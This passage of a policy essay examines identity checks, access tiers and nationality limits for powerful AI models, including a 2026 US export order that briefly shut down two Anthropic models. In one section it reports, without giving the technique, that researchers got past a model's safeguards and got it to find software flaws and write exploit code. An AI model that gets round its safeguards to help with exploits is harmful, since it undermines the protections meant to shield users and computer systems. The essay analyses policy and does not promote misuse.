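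Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 accounts are compromised during a year, and that the system flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 compromised accounts and 999 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of the alarms would be correct. Closing every flagged account automatically would mostly punish honest users. The provider therefore needs people to review the alarms, and those people will read private conversations.

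### The attacker's cheapest alternative

Making one route to a capability harder helps only if the other routes are hard too. Suppose, using invented prices, that a group wants help breaking into computers and has three options: pass the identity check under a false name for $5,000, rent a verified account for $1,000, or run a freely downloadable model on rented computers for $200. If the downloaded model is good enough, the group needs to spend only $200, however strict the provider's check is. Tightening the check until a false identity cost $50,000 would make applying harder for honest people without changing the group's plans.

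Downloadable models have become very capable. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can now download. It scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. On its test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. But attackers can instead download another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solves 85.7% by Moonshot's count. Removing the material therefore lowered the score of Moonshot's own model by 9.5 points, but lowered the best score available to attackers on this test by only 4.8.

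The released model's predecessor, Kimi K3, came out in July, about three months earlier, and solved 33.3% of the same tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, examined it at the time. According to The Decoder, K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, but its safeguards didn't block exploit development, and it helped without refusing. The free alternative has become much more capable since then.

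Access tiers can still protect whatever the best closed models do that free ones can't, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind those models. In computer security, even a delay of a few months is useful, because defenders with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The case is weakest for a tier that restricts help people could already get from a downloaded model. A provider could test the leading open models on its restricted tasks every few months and drop the identity check for any task they do as well as its own model. That would also help the independent researchers and retired experts who can't pass the check.

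The comparison may give a different result in biology. A good score on software exploits doesn't show that an open model can help someone alter a virus. Feldman and colleagues also point out that most biological designs have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory, so an attacker needs equipment, materials and skilled people whichever model supplies the design. But if the laboratory work is the harder part, a strict check on the model will add less to the total difficulty than it seems to.

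### Whether giving a name deters misuse

An identity check might also reduce misuse by deterring people who could pass it but don't want to give their name. In the largest test of this idea, a South Korean law required large websites from 2007 to verify users' real identities before letting them post comments. A year later, the Korea Communications Commission found that the share of comments it judged malicious had fallen only from 13.9% to 13.0%.

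In a more favourable analysis, Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti found that swearing and similar behaviour fell by as much as 30% overall. But the effect was strongest among people who posted only one or two comments, and the heaviest commenters changed little. If misuse of AI followed the same pattern, named accounts would discourage idly curious people but have much less effect on determined ones.

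Users could also avoid name checks by using foreign websites. In 2009 Google switched off comments and uploads on the Korean version of YouTube instead of verifying names, and Koreans could get them back by choosing another country in the settings. The identity data held by Korean websites also attracted thieves. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. In 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the name-verification law, finding that it restricted free speech without a clear public benefit and noting that users had moved to foreign websites.

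Abusive comments are a poor guide to whether verifying names would deter planned attacks. People often write them in anger, and the penalty is usually small. Someone planning to break into a hospital's computers or grow a pathogen has longer to think and faces years in prison, so having to verify their name might deter them more. But they might also use that time to find an account in someone else's name.

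The American fraud cases show that being on record by name doesn't deter everyone from fraud. The buyers of false diplomas applied for licences under their own names, and the Texas physician was a registered prescriber. But these cases include only people who weren't deterred, and nobody can count those who considered fraud and decided against it.

Companies that make DNA to order offer a possible comparison, because they have long checked both the sequences in an order and the customer who placed it. In most countries this screening is voluntary, and some companies are more careful than others. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that should have raised concern with 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. The test shows that a screening policy doesn't guarantee that a company will ask the right questions, but it didn't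 measure whether screening discourages real attackers, who may never place an order or may choose a company that doesn't screen.

AI providers have the same difficulty. If a company's filters caught fewer dangerous requests after it introduced named accounts, some attackers might have given up, and others might have moved to a downloadable model. The company could see that it was catching fewer requests, but not where those users had gone.

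## Access across borders

An AI provider also has to decide how to treat users in other countries, whose documents it may not recognise and whose medical boards it may never have dealt with. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, but the company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. That Friday, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told the company by letter that it would now need a licence to export either model or release it to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties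 if the company didn't comply.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that evening. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reposted the statement under the same title, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. It stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

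Lutnick's letter didn't explain the concern. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Its test results are specific and suggest a small risk, but the company wanted its product back on sale. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control agency, told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself (S&P Global, 2026).

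Whichever side was right, the concern was about a trick that works equally well for Americans. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order singled out foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This argument is convincing because the regulation Lutnick cited is about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet his order also covered Canadian office workers.

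On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. By then, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had promised to report security risks and work with the government on future releases, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

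Nobody built a nationality check in those 18 days. Anthropic could have obeyed the order as written only if it already had such a check, and because a mistake carried criminal penalties, it had good reason to block everyone. The order therefore cut off American defenders as well as foreign attackers.

### Whether access counts as an export

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule normally applies to technology such as chip designs, and it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot's users.

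Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives strong reasons to doubt that remote access to an AI model is an export. Users receive an answer but never see the model's source code or weights, the numbers that make it work. The US export control agency has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. In three opinions since 2009, the agency also advised companies that remote use of software isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that they didn't already cover it.

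The government could make two arguments in reply. The first is that someone can train a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. The second is that some answers, such as a working exploit, might themselves be controlled technology. The second argument seems better, but it would justify restricting those answers rather than the whole model.

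Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in a Washington court on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). The company argues that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. If courts agree, Congress would probably have to pass a new law before officials could make AI companies exclude ordinary users by nationality.

### Nationality, residence and place of login

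An internet address shows roughly where a login comes from, and a billing address suggests where someone lives, but neither shows nationality. The June order also didn't depend on nationality alone.

Export rules use the term "foreign person", which excludes US citizens and permanent residents (green card holders). Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) wrote that the order covered green card holders, but the definition that Harvard Law Review cites exempts them. The confusion is understandable because Anthropic's statement said "foreign national", which in ordinary English would include green card holders.

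Here is how the order would have treated four hypothetical people:

| Person | Passport | Home | Apparent place of login | Allowed to use Fable 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American working in Berlin | US | Germany | Germany | Yes |
| German in Ohio with a green card | German | US | US | Yes |
| German in Ohio on a work visa | German | US | US | No |
| German in Berlin whose connection runs through Virginia | German | Germany | US | No |

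If Anthropic had blocked foreign internet addresses, it would have made the wrong decision about three of these four people. If it had checked passports, it would have wrongly refused the German with a green card. To decide all four cases correctly, it would also have needed to know their immigration status.

Driving licences, the most common American identity document, wouldn't have helped much. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that in most states they don't show citizenship, and foreigners on a visa can get one. A US passport would prove citizenship, but only about half of Americans have one. The EU wallet will be better, because its identity data includes nationality and a user could show that alone. It still wouldn't show whether a German has the right to live permanently in the US.

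### Behind an employer's software

Many people use a model without having an account with its developer. Suppose an Indian engineer in Bangalore uses a coding tool that her American employer built on Claude. Her request goes to the employer's server in Virginia, which forwards it to Anthropic with the employer's API key. Anthropic can see the American customer and the server's location, but not the engineer's nationality, where she lives or where she is working. If an automated agent sends the request overnight, it isn't obvious whose nationality should determine access.

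Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that the order could apply to all these indirect uses, including tools that automatically switch to the newest model. Forrester's *Total Recall* adds that, besides excluding people by nationality on its own website, Anthropic would have had to show that the companies hosting and reselling its models, and their customers, could exclude the same people.

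An employer is much better placed to do this. US employers already record whether new staff are citizens, permanent residents or visa holders, because immigration law requires it. Firms that handle controlled technology have also managed foreign employees' access for decades. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) describes their usual method, a written plan that sets out who may see what, how the firm screens staff and how it checks that the plan works. If a foreign employee's role requires access to controlled material, the firm applies for a licence for that employee and sends the government their résumé.

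Nationality plays a small part in the better versions of this vetting. Under the US rules for military technology, an employer can in some cases give a foreigner access after checking for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their officials, or business ties there. These are better evidence of risk than nationality, but investigating them is expensive and very intrusive. A company might reasonably vet a few hundred employees this way, but not millions of subscribers.

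A cruder rule that barred everyone except citizens and permanent residents could exclude some of the people best able to repair a model's safeguards, including some of Anthropic's own staff. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security, though many of them will have since become citizens or permanent residents.

### Two readings of a privacy policy

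While the models were offline, people noticed that Anthropic was changing its privacy policy so that, from 8 July, it could ask users to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances". Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested that the company might be preparing to bring the blocked models back. Others speculated that it would admit only users who proved they were American. Tech Jacks Solutions had to correct an earlier report that Fable 5 had already returned. Some versions of that story included nationality checks.

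Anthropic's new ID rules gave flagged users a way to appeal. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at the company, said the rules were "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026).

The dates mostly support Anthropic. It published the policy on 8 June, four days before Lutnick's letter, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide a week before the policy took effect. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* also explains that the change applied only to consumer accounts, so it would have left out the businesses and software developers whose users were hardest to identify.

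Shihipar said that on 17 June, five days after the order, Anthropic had updated its verification rules for appeals. The timing explains some of the suspicion that the company was planning citizenship checks, though it doesn't show that it was. The policy's wording also covers much more than appeals. Anthropic could use the same passport check to enforce a nationality rule if a government later demanded one.

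### A licence from another EU country

Licences raise a different problem, because a physician's right to practise usually doesn't extend across borders. The EU has the most developed system for recognising foreign qualifications, under a 2005 directive. Between 2020 and 2024, more than 185,000 professionals had their qualifications recognised in another EU country, according to EurETA's *Professional Qualifications Directive*.

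Physicians have one of the easier routes. EU law requires at least five years and 5,500 hours of basic medical training, so France must accept Dr Brandt's German medical degree without examining what she studied. The same approach applies to general nurses, dentists, midwives, pharmacists, vets and architects. For most other regulated professions, the new country compares the training with its own and may ask for a test or a period of supervised work. The directive doesn't help biologists or security testers who hold no licence.

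The European Professional Card puts part of this process online. It is available only to general care nurses, pharmacists, physiotherapists, mountain guides and estate agents, so doctors can't get one (European Union's *European Professional Card*). The applicant's home authority checks and certifies her documents, which would be useful to an AI provider. But the card is an electronic record that she passed certain checks, and she must still register in the new country, according to another guide with the same title. It therefore doesn't prove that she has a current licence. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, reports that professionals make little use of the card and that recognition procedures are still not very digital. The Commission planned to propose reforms in the third quarter of 2026, including simpler rules for qualifications from outside the EU (Europass' *Strengthening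 labour mobility through Skills Portability Initiative*).

An AI provider doesn't need to wait for recognition, which determines whether Dr Brandt may treat patients in Lyon. The provider mainly wants evidence that she is trained and that a regulator can discipline her, so it could accept her German credential wherever she is.

The EU's alert system, which began in 2016, could tell the provider more, but AI companies can't read the alerts because they go through a closed network for public authorities. If a German authority restricts or bans a health professional, even temporarily, it must warn every other member state within three days. Authorities must also send an alert when a court finds that someone used false qualifications to apply for recognition.

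Suppose Dr Brandt is registered in both Germany and Austria, and Germany suspends her. Austria learns of the suspension within days but has to decide under its own law whether to act. Until it acts, she can show an AI provider a valid Austrian credential. If she proves only that she is a physician, without giving her name, the provider can't check whether another country has suspended her. The provider could reduce this risk by accepting credentials only from issuers that promise to review a licence whenever they receive an alert.

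### A doctor whose register is on paper

Suppose that Dr Sesay works in a country where the medical council keeps its register on paper. She has a real licence, but an AI provider cannot look her up online, and she has no digital credential for her phone.

She could send the provider a letter from the council saying that she is in good standing. Regulators often ask for such a letter when a doctor moves abroad, but they usually want the council to send it directly, because an applicant could forge one. The provider would have to find the council's real address, write to it and wait for a reply. If the council suspended her the following month, the provider wouldn't find out unless it wrote again.

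International services can verify some foreign qualifications. EPIC, run by an American non-profit, sends a doctor's diploma to the medical school that awarded it and asks the school to confirm that it is genuine. Britain's General Medical Council relies on EPIC for doctors who trained abroad. An AI provider could use it too, although confirmation may take weeks, the doctor has to pay, and a diploma doesn't prove that the doctor is currently licensed.

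A provider has little commercial reason to go to this trouble for a few doctors in a poor country. Yet Dr Sesay may be the first physician to see a new outbreak, with no specialist nearby to ask. A rule that admits "licensed physicians" would exclude her because of how her country keeps its records.

### Which programmes have country limits

AI companies' present programmes already treat countries differently, though not usually by the user's nationality:

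| Programme or release | Limit | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | United States | Where the clinician has a licence |
| OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind | US university laboratories | Where the institution is |
| Daybreak Blue and Red | Some regions | The applicant's region |
| OpenAI organisation verification | Supported countries, for ID checks | Which country issued the ID |
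| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | No fixed list, but Anthropic considers local laws | Where the organisation operates |
| Mythos 5 from 26 to 30 June 2026 | Organisations on a US government list | Whether officials had approved the organisation |

OpenAI's main biology programmes list no such limits, but Dr Sesay's hospital would have to apply and convince OpenAI that it had suitable safeguards.

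Some limits on access last only a few weeks. On the day the government partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which developers can show officials a model up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Foreign hospitals and security teams may therefore get a new model later than American ones, even if no rule excludes them.

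### Accepting another state's e-ID

One remedy is for countries to accept each other's e-IDs. EU countries have done this for public services since 2018. If a French agency's website requires a login at assurance level "substantial" or "high", it must generally accept a German identity card, because Germany has formally notified its scheme and other member states were able to examine it. Private companies may accept these e-IDs but usually don't have to.

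Agreements outside Europe are much weaker. Singapore and Australia signed a memorandum on digital identity in 2020, and US and EU officials have compared their assurance levels, but neither step obliges anyone to accept a foreign login. The United States has no national e-ID for other countries to recognise. None of these arrangements appears to mention access to AI.

Even complete recognition wouldn't establish Dr Sesay's profession, and it relies on the issuing state's honesty. According to British investigators, two Russian military intelligence officers flew to England in 2018 on genuine Russian passports in false names and poisoned a former spy in Salisbury. Checking the passports couldn't have revealed the false names, because the state that issued the passports had chosen the names.

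The EU's rules are poorly suited to such a case because they leave it to the issuing state to suspend a compromised e-ID. That works for an accident like Estonia's faulty chips, which the government wanted to fix, but not if the government is responsible for the deception. Other states could complain. An AI provider could stop accepting that country's e-ID, but that would also lock out every honest holder.

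### Keeping a list of trusted issuers

Countries or companies could keep a list of bodies whose signatures they trust, instead of recognising whole national systems. A medical board would publish its public key, and the operator of the list would confirm that the key belonged to the board. Any AI provider could then check a credential from that board without a separate agreement.

Lists of trusted issuers work well for other documents. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, runs a directory of the keys that border officers use to check passport chips. EU countries publish lists of the firms they have approved to issue trusted credentials. During the Covid-19 pandemic, nearly 80 countries and territories joined an EU system for checking one another's vaccination certificates, and the World Health Organization later built its own network on the same technology. There seems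 to be no worldwide list of medical boards that sign digital licences, and many boards don't issue them.

In October 2021, Covid certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler circulated online, and official apps accepted them as valid. The signing keys were apparently safe, and somebody had misused access to a national issuing system. A verifier can use a list of trusted issuers to check who signed a statement, but not whether the statement is true.

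The operator's main power is to remove an issuer from the list. Web browsers use a similar list of firms trusted to issue the certificates that identify websites. In 2011, a hacker broke into one of these firms, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists within days of learning about the Google certificate. This protected users worldwide, but the Dutch government had to replace DigiNotar's certificates on many of its websites.

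AI companies could respond quickly if they controlled their own lists. If an international body ran the list, governments might argue for months about whether a member had cheated, and the accused state could have a vote. But a company could act too hastily, dropping a small country's medical board over a minor problem because few customers would complain.

A provider could also compare the number of credentials with the size of the profession. If a country has 400 infectious-disease specialists and 600 people sign up with that title, something is wrong. This check might expose an official who sells licences in bulk, but not an intelligence service that needs only one false virologist.

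### Letting institutions vouch

Lutnick's letter of 26 June is the clearest working example of the third remedy. It removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex "and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government approved each organisation, which then decided which of its staff should have the model. A German engineer at an American company listed in the annex could use Mythos 5 again without proving her nationality to Anthropic.

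The arrangement dealt with the problem that had shut the models down, because an employer knows its own staff. But it lasted only four days before Lutnick lifted the controls altogether, so there is no evidence of how well the listed organisations would have guarded their access for longer. It also did nothing for people outside the list, which Lutnick could change at any time. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other American and international security partners.

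Vouching could help Dr Sesay before her country has either an e-ID or an online register. Her hospital could confirm that she works there and has patients. If the provider didn't know the hospital, a foreign university or international medical charity that worked with the hospital could vouch for her instead.

A dishonest state could still set up a false laboratory, as Feldman and colleagues warned, or use a real one as cover. But the provider could exclude that laboratory without excluding every doctor in the country. This advantage disappears where the state controls all the universities and hospitals, because their word is then no more reliable than the medical board's. In such a country, a foreign partner with its own staff there would be the most credible source, though it would know only the few doctors it worked with.
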